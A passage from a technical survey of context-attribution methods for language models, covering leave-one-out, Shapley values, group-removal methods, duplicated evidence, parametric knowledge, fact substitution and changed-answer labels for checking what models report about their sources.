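Here n is the number of sources and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

With two sources, A comes first in half the orders and second in the other half:

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(no sources)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

- Either source is enough: ½ × 2.89 + ½ × 0 = 1.45 nats
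- Both sources are needed: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2.89 = 1.45 nats

The value for B is the same. Both sources now pass the factor-of-two cutoff of 0.69 nats, which corrects the labels for the newspaper reports. The values also add up to the joint effect of 2.89. But the values are identical in the two cases, so you can't tell from them whether A and B are copies or two halves of the evidence. Two unrelated sources that each made the statement 4.2 times as probable would also have these values.

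*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains why the rule is attractive. It is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the total effect.
- Sources that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- A source that never adds anything gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two quantities, a source's value is the sum of its values for each.

Because log-probabilities add across sentences, the fourth condition makes a source's value for a whole response equal to the sum of its values for the individual sentences.

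Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, say that log-probabilities generally violate these conditions because documents interact. This seems to misread the fourth condition, which concerns adding two quantities measured on the same sources. It does not require the effects of two sources to add up, and the Shapley value meets all four conditions however strongly the sources interact.

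Under the first condition, every extra copy shrinks the share of the others. The table extends the newspaper case to more reports. Its last column gives a copy's average effect when a separate coin toss decides whether each of the others stays. ContextCite fits a linear formula to many random removals like these. If the tester fitted it to log-probabilities, the copy's weight in the formula would approach that average.

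| Number of copies | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Average effect under random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

With five copies, every Shapley value is below 0.69, and all the labels are wrong again. The values in the last column fall faster because a copy matters only if all the others are missing.

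Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a context with n sources has 2ⁿ possible sets of sources, which is 1,024 for ten sources and more than a trillion for 40. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes them only for small numbers of documents. One step of its method assumes that documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic, since documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

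*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by changing what it measures. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set for a point is the highest score in the set, which is simple enough that exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. Sources that support the same point divide the credit for it. Two sources that establish a point only in combination get too little credit, because the formula uses only the higher of their individual scores. Because the scores measure support, the resulting attributions are corroborative.

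### Shapley values on retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues tested how much the extra computation helps. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of two datasets. Each question came with ten documents, five of them relevant. With so few documents, they could compute exact Shapley values and search every combination for the k documents whose joint removal lowered the log-probability most.

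On Natural Questions, for k from 2 to 5, the top k documents by Shapley value included 70% to 80% of those documents, and the top k by leave-one-out included 52% to 62%. A random choice would include 20% at k = 2 and 50% at k = 5, so leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance at k = 5, with about 60%. ContextCite with 100 runs reached 73% to 82%, which matches exact Shapley values with a tenth of the compute.

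They also built 20 sets of documents about fictional subjects for each of three situations. In the first, two documents were near-duplicates. All the methods gave the first duplicate a higher score, and when the researchers swapped the order, the scores swapped too. They call this position bias, but the higher score may correctly reflect where the wording came from. In the example they print, the model's answer follows the wording of whichever duplicate comes first, so removing that duplicate makes those exact words less probable even though the fact remains in the other.

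In the second situation, each document held a different part of the answer. The scores were similar to those for duplicates, with one document scoring high and the other slightly lower. Nematov and colleagues conclude that document scores cannot distinguish the two situations, which agrees with the calculation above.

In the third, the model needed one document to interpret the other, and all the methods gave most of the credit to the document with the direct answer. Nematov and colleagues consider this unfair, but in their example the unequal scores are a fair measure of how much the answer depended on each document. One document calls Lyra Vael the most popular actor on a planet, the other gives her salary, and the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor. A model given only the salary document can guess that the question is about her, while a model given only the other document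 can't guess the number.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

The two-source formula averages the effect of removing A from the full context, which tests whether A is necessary, and the effect of adding A to an empty context, which tests whether A is sufficient. These effects are more informative when reported separately. Each newspaper report is sufficient (2.89 nats) but not necessary (0), while each source about the architect is necessary (2.89) but not sufficient (0).

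Testing every source for sufficiency adds n runs to those for leave-one-out, plus one with no sources. These runs take little compute because each context holds at most one source. But the test marks too many sources as relevant. A passing mention of the right year could make the statement probable in an otherwise empty context, even if the model ignored it when better evidence was available. A tester should therefore report the leave-one-out and sufficiency results side by side instead of marking a source as relevant whenever it passes either test.

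*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) defines sufficiency and necessity for sets of worked examples in a prompt. A set is sufficient if including it makes the model's answers correct, and necessary if removing any part of it makes at least one answer wrong. By this definition, the two newspaper reports form a set that is sufficient but not necessary, because the answer stays correct when one report is removed. The two sources about the architect form a set that is both sufficient and necessary.

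Trinh and colleagues interpret their accuracy tests the same way. They conclude that the rest of the context can supply the same information if the top k sources are enough for a correct answer but removing them lowers accuracy only a little. For Llama 3 8B, the two sources that a method called TokenShapley ranked highest recovered 59% of the accuracy gained from the context, while removing them reduced that gain by only 19%.

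Their combined score, which is based on the product of the two shares, hides this pattern because it is zero in both cases. In the newspaper case, the top source alone recovers everything, but removing it has no effect. In the architect case, removing the top source loses everything, but that source recovers nothing alone. Any method would fail at k = 1, even if it chose well, while a method that picked A and B would get a perfect score at k = 2.

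### Removing pairs and groups

The most direct remedy is to remove sources together. For a pair, the tester can subtract the joint effect from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A) + effect(B) − effect(A and B together)

This is 0 + 0 − 2.89 = −2.89 for the newspaper reports and 2.89 + 2.89 − 2.89 = +2.89 for the sources about the architect. A negative result means the sources overlap, a positive one means they work together, and zero means their effects add up. In the Tarnwick bridge example, removing s1 and s2 together lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.05, a joint effect of 2.77 nats. Their separate effects add up to 2.91 nats, so the two sources depend on each other only slightly.

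Once the tester has the leave-one-out effects, testing each pair takes one more run. A context of 40 sources has 780 pairs, which may be feasible to test, but it also has 9,880 groups of three. Testing pairs is not enough if a fact appears three times, because removing any two copies leaves the third in place and every pairwise interaction comes out as zero.

Testing takes much less computation if the tester already knows which sources belong together. The estimation method of Liaw and colleagues also works for removing whole groups, but it does not find the groups, so the tester must divide the context into fixed groups beforehand.

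Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the groups of sources that matter, assuming that there are only a few among the enormous number possible. They choose which sources to remove in each run using an error-correcting code, the kind of pattern engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. Decoding the results reveals the important groups without testing every possible group separately.

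SPEX gives every group of sources a coefficient. If A and B are the only sources and v is the log-probability, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction above, which is −0.72 for the newspaper reports and +0.72 for the sources about the architect. If there are other sources, the coefficient is an average over contexts with and without them. SPEX can therefore detect a fact that appears three times, because the third copy is missing from half of those contexts.

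Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on HotpotQA with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as the evidence. They warn that the method can fail if many groups matter at once, and that it may need too many runs for many uses.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 sources. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of sources matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, and decision trees learn this structure well. They fit trees to the results of random removals, then extract the important groups from the trees. Their largest tests used about 5,300 runs for a context of 100 sentences. With that many runs, ProxySPEX found more influential sources on HotpotQA than a linear formula did, but the original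 SPEX did not.

Even a few thousand runs per response is a lot for a large test set. A plan that takes less compute is to measure the effect of removing each source alone for every response, and to search for groups only where removing the whole context matters much more than expected from those single effects.

### How often documents repeat a fact

How much this matters in practice depends on how often evidence is copied. Yuan and colleagues counted copies in two benchmarks that ask questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. MMLongBench-Doc uses whole PDFs and marks the pages that hold the evidence. MMDocRAG gives a model 15 candidate quotes per question, some images, and marks the ones the model should cite.

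For 420 questions, they split the answer into the facts it required and looked for every passage that established each fact. They counted a passage outside the marked evidence as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing and established the fact by itself, so "about a third" was only a loose copy of "33%".

In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 154 of 160 questions were suitable, and the 19.5% rate given earlier is the share of those 154 that had a strict copy. In MMDocRAG, 28% of 196 suitable questions had an unmarked quote that supplied a required fact on its own. Copies were most common in financial reports, where about half the questions had one, and rare in tutorial slides. In about half of the MMLongBench-Doc cases, the copy was in a different form, such as a sentence that restated a value from a chart.

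A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, following a written protocol. Two people then checked 60 of the questions without seeing its labels. They agreed closely with each other and confirmed 28 of the 30 questions Claude had marked as having strict copies. They also found copies in four of the 30 it had marked as having none. Correcting for this raises the rates to about a third in both benchmarks, but the correction is based on only 15 questions per benchmark. An earlier sample of 60 questions, used while developing the protocol, had a rate of 43%, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

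### Covering one copy or all of them

Yuan and colleagues then measured how copies affect a removal test. They gave each model six pages that included the marked evidence and a copy of it, and covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. For the one text-only model, they replaced the lines with a placeholder instead. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct. The controls are questions whose evidence seemed to appear only once.

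| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Still correct with the marked evidence covered | Still correct with every known copy covered | Controls still correct with the evidence covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed the same when the marked evidence was removed but changed when every copy was removed. In each of these cases, removing only one region would have made the evidence look unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the pages does not explain the result.

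These percentages represent only 12 to 16 answers per model, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the 95% interval runs from 37% to 75%. The researchers chose questions for which a copy was always present, so the figures do not show how often removal tests fail overall. InternVL3-8B and GPT-6.1 Sol failed a check set in advance, because too many of their control answers survived. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible somewhere, for example in a picture. Such answers tend to survive both masks, which makes the measured effect of copies smaller.

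Copies also distort the results of methods that remove many sources at random. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 removals on the questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly, using blocks of text as sources. The block with the marked evidence had an average rank of 2.7 across the 44 controls and 13.0 across 24 questions with copies. With copies, its score was about a third of its score in the controls, but the scores of all the copies added up to nearly the same amount as the single block's score in the controls. ContextCite had divided the credit among the copies, much as in the calculation for random removal above. The scores of individual blocks changed considerably between 64 and 128 removals, so only the averages are reliable.

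Discarding unclear cases, as De Grandis and colleagues do, seems to remove many of the questions where copies matter. Their dataset includes 78 of the 115 questions that Yuan and colleagues found to have no copies, but only 11 of the 30 with copies. Yuan and colleagues did not have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filters caused the difference.

A tester has to find all the copies of a fact before covering them. Yuan and colleagues automated this search with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model reads the marked region and writes down the fact that the region provides, along with the exact numbers or names. The system then collects other passages that contain those strings or have similar wording. The model checks whether each passage states the same fact by itself, and the system covers each one that does.

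For the three smaller models, this lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Covering every annotated copy in the same way, in whole blocks, lowered it to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of that reduction. It did so despite finding only about half of the copies in whole documents, partly because a test only needs the copies in the model's input.

Covering every passage that contained one of the strings, without the check, lowered survival further. But a number such as "41%" can appear in many unrelated places, and this rule covered three times the area and changed 9.5% of the control answers, compared with 3.3% with the check. The version with the check is better for relevance labels, because removing unrelated text creates effects unrelated to the fact.

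### What a label can establish

Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions. One is whether a region is necessary, meaning that the answer changes if that region alone is removed. Leave-one-out tests this, and it correctly shows that none of the newspaper reports is necessary. A report can still support the answer, and the model can still have used the context, even if removing that report changes nothing.

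To find out whether the answer depends on the fact, the tester has to remove every copy at once. If the statement stays probable, either the tester missed a copy or the model does not need one, since it can rely on its own knowledge, which masking the document does not remove.

Removal tests cannot show which copy the model used. Suppose one model takes the year from report A and uses B only if A is missing, while another takes it from B and uses A only if B is missing. Both give the statement a probability of 0.90 when at least one report is present and 0.05 when neither is, so every possible removal has the same result for both models. Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and interactions are calculated from those results, so they are the same too.

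Changing the year in one report would show which report the model follows when the two disagree, but the original context had no such conflict. Differences in wording can show which copy shaped the sentence, as in the example from Nematov and colleagues, but the fact could still have come from the other copy. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the model, for instance from swapping internal states between runs.

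A tester grading attribution methods can avoid choosing between copies of a fact by treating them as one item and giving full credit to a method that ranks any of them first. Yuan and colleagues recommend marking evidence in sets for this reason. When they rescored the citations of 91 systems on MMDocRAG this way, 11% of the pairs among the 65 stronger systems changed order. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th place to 4th. It cited about two quotes per question, whereas the original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy.

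## When the model already knows the fact

No model could have learned the opening date of the invented bridge in Tarnwick, but most questions are about real things. Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the context has one sentence that gives the year, 1937, and another about summer fog. With both sentences in place, the model states the year with a probability of 0.97. Because the date also appeared many times in its training data, the probability might be 0.95 without the first sentence and 0.96 without the second. These are drops of 0.02 and 0.01 nats in log probability, so at any sensible threshold the sentence that answers the question gets the same label as the one about fog.

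A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone. In a removal test, this knowledge acts like another copy of the evidence that the tester cannot delete. If removing a source has little effect, the source may therefore be irrelevant to the statement, or it may support the statement but the model could have made the statement without it.

### Running the model with no context

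Running the model once more with the question but none of the sources helps to tell these cases apart. The table shows invented probabilities for a statement in three situations where removing a source has almost no effect.

| Situation | Full context | One source removed | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed source is irrelevant, and another source gives the fact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The removed source gives the fact, and another source repeats it | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
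| The model knows the fact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last column identifies the known fact, but it doesn't distinguish irrelevant sources from repeated ones. That requires removing several sources together. The column also doesn't show which sources support a known fact, because the source removed in the last row could be either the one about the opening date or the one about the fog.

The run can also mislead if the tester scores the wrong words. In the Tarnwick example, "It has carried traffic since 1931" would be probable even without context, because the sentence before it already gives the year. The tester should therefore score the first mention of a fact. Wording causes the opposite error, because a model that can state every fact in a 30-token sentence may still give that exact sentence a low probability without the article its phrasing came from. The tester can avoid this by scoring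 only the token that states the fact, or by letting the model answer afresh and checking whether the answer is right.

Benchmark builders usually have the model generate a new answer after removing the evidence. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models answered 16% to 36% of questions about Mexican regulations correctly without the evidence and 97% to 100% with it. For the questions answered correctly without evidence, a removal test could find no relevant source even if the model had used the passage.

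Some benchmarks exclude questions that models can answer without the context. *RECON* (2026), which tests how AI agents reason over long records, gave three models 1,604 questions without the records and dropped any that at least two models answered correctly, leaving 1,414. This kind of filter reflects only what the filtering models know. A newer model may know some of the remaining answers, so anyone making relevance labels should run the check on the model that wrote the statement.

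Dropping statements of known facts makes the labels cleaner, but people often give a model documents about things it learned in training, and a test set without such cases can't show how a method handles them. It is better to keep these statements, record the no-context probability beside each label, and report results for known and unknown facts separately.

### What a model can recall

A failed no-context run is weaker evidence that the model lacks a fact than a successful run is that the model has it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original article up to just before the answer. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the relation in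 reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed the stricter test on 25% to 33% of them.

When a tester deletes one sentence, the rest of the article can still prompt the model to recall the deleted fact. Suppose an obscure date has a probability of 0.97 with the full context, 0.90 without the sentence that gives it, and 0.20 with no context. The surrounding text may have helped the model recall the date, though a tester would probably conclude that another source repeats it. To check, the tester can delete every sentence that gives the date and keep everything else. If the date stays probable, the model is recalling it with help from the context, unless the tester has missed a copy.

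According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning before answering can also help models recall facts they could otherwise almost never produce, partly because writing down related facts leads them to the right one. The no-context run should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the original response.

A model can know a fact and still almost never state it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts. This is a good reason not to write that a model "does not know" a fact just because it failed to state it. Such hidden knowledge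 matters less for relevance labels, because if a model gives an answer with the source but would practically never give it without the source, the source caused the answer.

### Training the fact into the model

Researchers seldom know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily compare the same model with and without a piece of knowledge. Trinh and colleagues set up that comparison by training models further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then measured how the scores of four attribution methods changed.

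The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each comes with six passages, three from the texts used for the extra training and three from texts held out of that training. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then joined the chosen six into one readable document, with markers showing where each began. Without context, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before the extra training and 76.6% after it. Qwen 3 8B went from 53.8% to 96.8%.

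Four measures summarise the results. The base-model context attribution score (BCS) is the accuracy-based top-k passage score described earlier, computed on the model before the extra training.

Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training. If A₁ is 1 when both rankings put the same passage first and 0 otherwise, and A₂, A₃ and so on are the shares of the top two, top three and so on that both rankings have in common, then

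CAC = 0.5 A₁ + 0.25 A₂ + 0.125 A₃ + …

The top passage carries half the weight, so swapping only the first two passages cuts the score from about 1 to about 0.5.

The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so it is high only if both are high. With Llama 3 8B and k = 1, TracLLM had a BCS of 0.61 and a CAC of 0.36, for an APS of 0.45.

The last measure, source separation precision (SSP), is the share of passages that a method correctly assigns to the training texts or the held-out ones. It uses only questions that the model could answer without context after the extra training but not before. The methods produce only scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert each score into a predicted origin. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they used the above-average-share rule described earlier. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's score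 with how well the model answers without context.

On Llama 3 8B, CAC was between 0.36 and 0.43 for the four methods. Across all three models, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated orderings of six passages would have an average CAC of 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how one treats the end of the list, so for most methods the ranking before the extra training was little better than a random guess at the ranking after it.

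SSP was close to the chance level of 0.5 everywhere, with a best result of 0.52 for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. AUROC was also near 0.5 on the two smaller models, so a different cutoff would not have helped.

The low consistency is hard to interpret. Trinh and colleagues chose all six passages for their relevance, so several may have had nearly equal effects, and small changes could reorder them. They also report no control trained on unrelated text, which would show how much any extra training changes the rankings. TokenShapley's results suggest that falling scores are not the whole explanation. After the training, scores shifted lower for the three methods based on the response's probability, but the spread of scores barely changed for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations. TokenShapley's rankings still changed about as much as those of the other three.

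The source separation test may also require a method to distinguish passages whose removal effects are similar, because its labels record which collection a passage came from. After the extra training, the model can answer these questions with no passages at all, so it may not need the held-out passages any more than the ones it has studied. An accurate method would then find small effects for all six passages.

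### Whether a supporting source should keep its score

Trinh and colleagues call a method faithful only if a passage that supports the answer keeps its rank after the model has learned the same fact. A contributive method should not always pass that test. Suppose that before the model learns the fact, a passage raises a statement's probability from 0.10 to 0.90, an effect of 2.20 nats. Afterwards, the probability is 0.93 without the passage and 0.97 with it, an effect of 0.04 nats. Each effect is correct for the model it was measured on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this consequence but note that users may find a low score for a supporting source unintuitive.

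Trinh and colleagues say they adopt the same contributive definition and describe a score as a property of the context and the model together. If so, a score may change when the model changes. To show that a method had failed, they would need to compare its scores after the extra training with the effects of removing sources, measured on that same model. AttriBoT, which approximates those effects directly, had a CAC of only 0.34 to 0.47, so the true effects probably changed about as much.

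Their concern is still real, because many people who use attribution scores want the passage that supports an answer, whether to check a claim or to decide which documents to keep. A method that drops the passage because the model has memorised its content doesn't help them. They need corroborative attribution, which depends only on the texts. Finding supporting evidence can differ sharply from estimating the effect of removal, as shown by the method that Cheng and colleagues trained to predict leave-one-out effects. On questions that the model could answer without the document, leave-one-out failed to find the human-marked evidence, while the trained method still found it. The trained method's result is useful to a reader looking for evidence, but it is wrong as an estimate of the effect of removal.

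The second reason is that a model can read a fact from the context even when it could have recalled it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, to detect whether an answer came from memory or from the context. They made sure that only one of these sources was available in each training example. If the model could name an entity without the passage in response to any of three prompts, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in.

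They then tried the probe on reading-comprehension questions that the model could already answer. When the model also had the right passage, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. With an unrelated passage, it classified 92% as coming from memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present. These results are only suggestive, because the probe's training examples never made the answer available from both memory and context. Its accuracy also fell to 72.4% when an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, so it may be responding partly to matching text.

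If the probe is right, removing the passage would have little effect in most of these cases, even though the model had used it. This correctly shows that the model did not *need* the passage, but it would be wrong to conclude that the answer came from somewhere else.

### Changing the fact instead of removing it

Abbas and colleagues tested whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or the model's memory by changing the fact in the passages and asking again. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly on 800 factual questions with five passages each. The share of claims that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.3% for the largest. Llama had the highest share, 15.7%, although it is about half the size of the largest Qwen model.

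Their first results were much higher because they had changed the value in the text of the passages but not in the titles, which made the models look more reliant on memory. For example, the text of a passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics now gave 2029, but its title still contained "2016". A model could read the answer there, and the test would count it as memory. Among the claims first labelled as memory, between 31% and 95% had the original value in a title or in the question. After they edited the titles too and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Deletion has a similar weakness, because a title left in the prompt makes its source look less important.

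The rates also depend on how far the new value is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at the default distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that dates a modern event to the nineteenth century, and Abbas and colleagues concede that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. The results for small changes are the best guide to ordinary use, because small changes give the model the least reason to reject the passage.

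In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the planted value and the one it had memorized, and added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Leave-one-out effects only weakly predict whether a claim came from the context or from memory, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 against these labels. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the claims from Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random ablations per claim, and its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance.

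The best approach compared the model's predictions with and without the context at the one token that carries the disputed value. One version measures the change in entropy, where entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. If the model is already certain of the year before it sees the passages, adding them changes the entropy little. This contrast had a mean AUROC of 0.79 over the six models. Similar contrasts measured over the whole sentence scored lower, at about 0.67 to 0.70, because most words in a sentence do not depend on where the fact came from.

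Signals measured only with the context present were useless on five of the six models. Once the passage is in the prompt, the model's confidence in the value is high whether or not it could produce that value without the passage. The information comes from the no-context run, which limits what the signal can show.

Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any context for 220 of its claims. After the edit, it answered from memory for only 29 of these and followed the changed passage for the other 191. Among the 205 claims whose value it could not produce, it gave the original value for 6. Knowing a fact made an answer from memory more than four times as likely, which is why the contrast works as well as it does. But the signal measures whether the model knew a fact rather than whether it used that knowledge, and among the known facts, where a tester most needs help, AUROC fell to 0.65.

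Even 0.79 is too low for flagging individual claims. Answers from memory are rare, so most of the claims the detector flagged came from the passages, and no more than 45% of the flags were correct at any setting on any model. The detector was also told which token to examine. When Abbas and colleagues instead made it search every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Why deletion and substitution disagree

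Deleting a passage removes its support for the true value without adding support for a different one. Changing the value in the passage makes it conflict with the model's memory, and the model's answer shows which one it follows. The table gives the expected results for a single passage that states a date.

| What the model does | Deleting the passage | Changing the date in the passage |
|---|---|---|
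| Does not know the date and reads it | Large drop | New date |
| Knows the date but follows the passage | Small drop | New date |
| Knows the date and keeps to it | Small drop | Original date |
| Recalls the date only when the passage reminds it | Large drop | Original date |

Deletion gives the same result for the two middle rows, which largely explains the weak AUROC of leave-one-out. For Qwen2.5-7B, these rows correspond to the 191 known facts for which it followed the passage and the 29 for which it did not. Leave-one-out can do a little better than chance because the model rarely answers from memory instead of the passage when it does not know the fact. The last row, where the tests seem to contradict each other, may account for some of the six claims whose original value the model gave after the edit but could not produce without context.

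A low AUROC against substitution labels thus shows that the effects of deletion are a poor guide to which of two conflicting values the model would choose, not that the method misjudges those effects. A tester with both sets of results can also identify passages that the model did not need but would have followed anyway, because deleting them has little effect while changing them changes the answer.

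### What substitution cannot label

Substitution creates a conflict that the original context did not have. Brink and colleagues object that the resulting labels confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves conflicts. A model might take a date from the passage when the passage agrees with its memory, and use its memory only when the two differ. The test would then attribute the original answer to memory, even though it came from the passage.

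How a model settles a disagreement also depends on its instructions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the right answer to the same conflict reverses when the prompt asks for the model's own knowledge instead of an answer based on the document. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compares a strict instruction, which puts the supplied evidence first, with a soft one that allows prior knowledge to override it. In its main test with edited evidence, each model gets only questions it has already answered correctly without retrieval. This restriction is sensible because a model can answer from memory only if it knows the fact. Abbas and colleagues found that the number of worked examples in the prompt matters too, with the memory rate for Qwen2.5-7B rising from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four.

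Many statements have no value to change. The method of Abbas and colleagues needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the answers to their main set of questions had such a number, but only 16.5% of the answers to a set of questions requiring long explanations did. In 19% to 24% of the records, the new answer contained neither the original value nor the planted one, so the test gave no label.

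The labels also cover only the value, not the whole statement. In the Tarnwick example, changing 1931 to 1958 could show that the year came from the context, but it would leave s2 without a label because s2 contains no date. Yet deleting s2 lowered the probability of the statement from 0.80 to 0.35.

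## Labels from changed answers, used to check what models say about their sources

Most of the labels so far need token probabilities. When these aren't available, a tester can remove a source, ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. If the model dates the Tarnwick bridge to 1931 with s1 in the context but to 1934 without it, s1 mattered. A single new answer could differ by chance, so the tester samples several and counts how many match the original.

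### Answers compared with probabilities

Counting answers takes much more computation than scoring a stored response. A model can score a stored response in a single pass, but it has to write a new answer one token at a time, and a model that reasons first may write thousands of tokens. With four samples per source, a context of 40 sources needs 160 new answers. The tester also has to decide whether two answers are the same, which is easy when the answer is a year and hard when it is a summary.

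In return, the count includes indirect influence, because a model that writes a new answer without s1 has no earlier sentence to copy the year from.

Counting changed answers can miss shifts in the model's probabilities. Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, made this objection to a related test, in which researchers insert a word into a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. The original test looked only at whether the word changed the model's choice. In a question with two options, the choice stays the same if its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, but changes if its probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Siegel and Heess therefore measured the total shift in the options' probabilities.

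Recording only whether a model's choice changed is coarser than measuring how far its probabilities moved, but it lost little when researchers compared whole models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) scored 75 models using both measures. Each score correlates how much inserted words mattered with whether the model's explanations mentioned them. The scores based on changed choices explained 92% of the variance in the scores based on probabilities. But each score summarises a whole dataset, so the two measures could still disagree about many individual words.

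### Four new answers and their noise

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used changed answers to test whether models correctly report what influenced them. In their main experiments, the only removable source is a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They sample one answer with the suggestion and four without it, then label the suggestion as follows:

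- It is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with the suggestion present and at most once in the four answers without it.
- It is not influential if the model gives some other answer, or if the suggested answer appears at least three times without the suggestion.
- It is unscored if the model gives the suggested answer and exactly two of the four new answers match it.

This rule does not count a suggestion as influential if it moves the model to a third answer or if the model considers and rejects it. The guidebook in s5 could therefore never count as influential, although removing it makes 1931 more probable.

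Four samples give a rough estimate. If the model gives the suggested answer at a rate of q without the suggestion, the chance of at most one match in four is

(1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³

For q = 0.5, the chance of zero or one matches is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The chance of three or four matches is also 5/16, which leaves 6/16 for the unscored band. A source exactly on the border therefore gets a definite label 5/8 of the time, and which label it gets is random.

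The table applies the same cutoffs to the bridge example, using the invented probabilities from earlier as the rates at which the answer "1931" returns.

| Source removed | Return rate | Labelled influential | Unscored | Labelled not influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (opened in 1931) | 0.10 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| s2 (local name) | 0.35 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| s3 (ferry) | 0.45 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
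| s4 (kite festival) | 0.78 | 4% | 18% | 79% |
| s5 (guidebook, 1934) | 0.96 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The factor-of-two rule always marks s2 as relevant and s3 as irrelevant, while four samples often give them the same label or none. The kite festival sentence also gets a false label 4% of the time, so in a context with 35 such sentences, about one would be falsely labeled for each statement.

The rule also ignores how often the model gives the answer when every source is present. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 30% of the time, whatever the tester removes. When it gives that answer, an irrelevant source has a 65% chance of counting as influential, because the model would probably not have repeated the answer anyway. To avoid this, a tester can also sample several answers with the full context. Zhou and colleagues did this as a check, sampling eight answers with the suggestion and eight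 without it. Suggestions they had labelled influential raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 0.8 on average, and the others raised it by less than 0.1.

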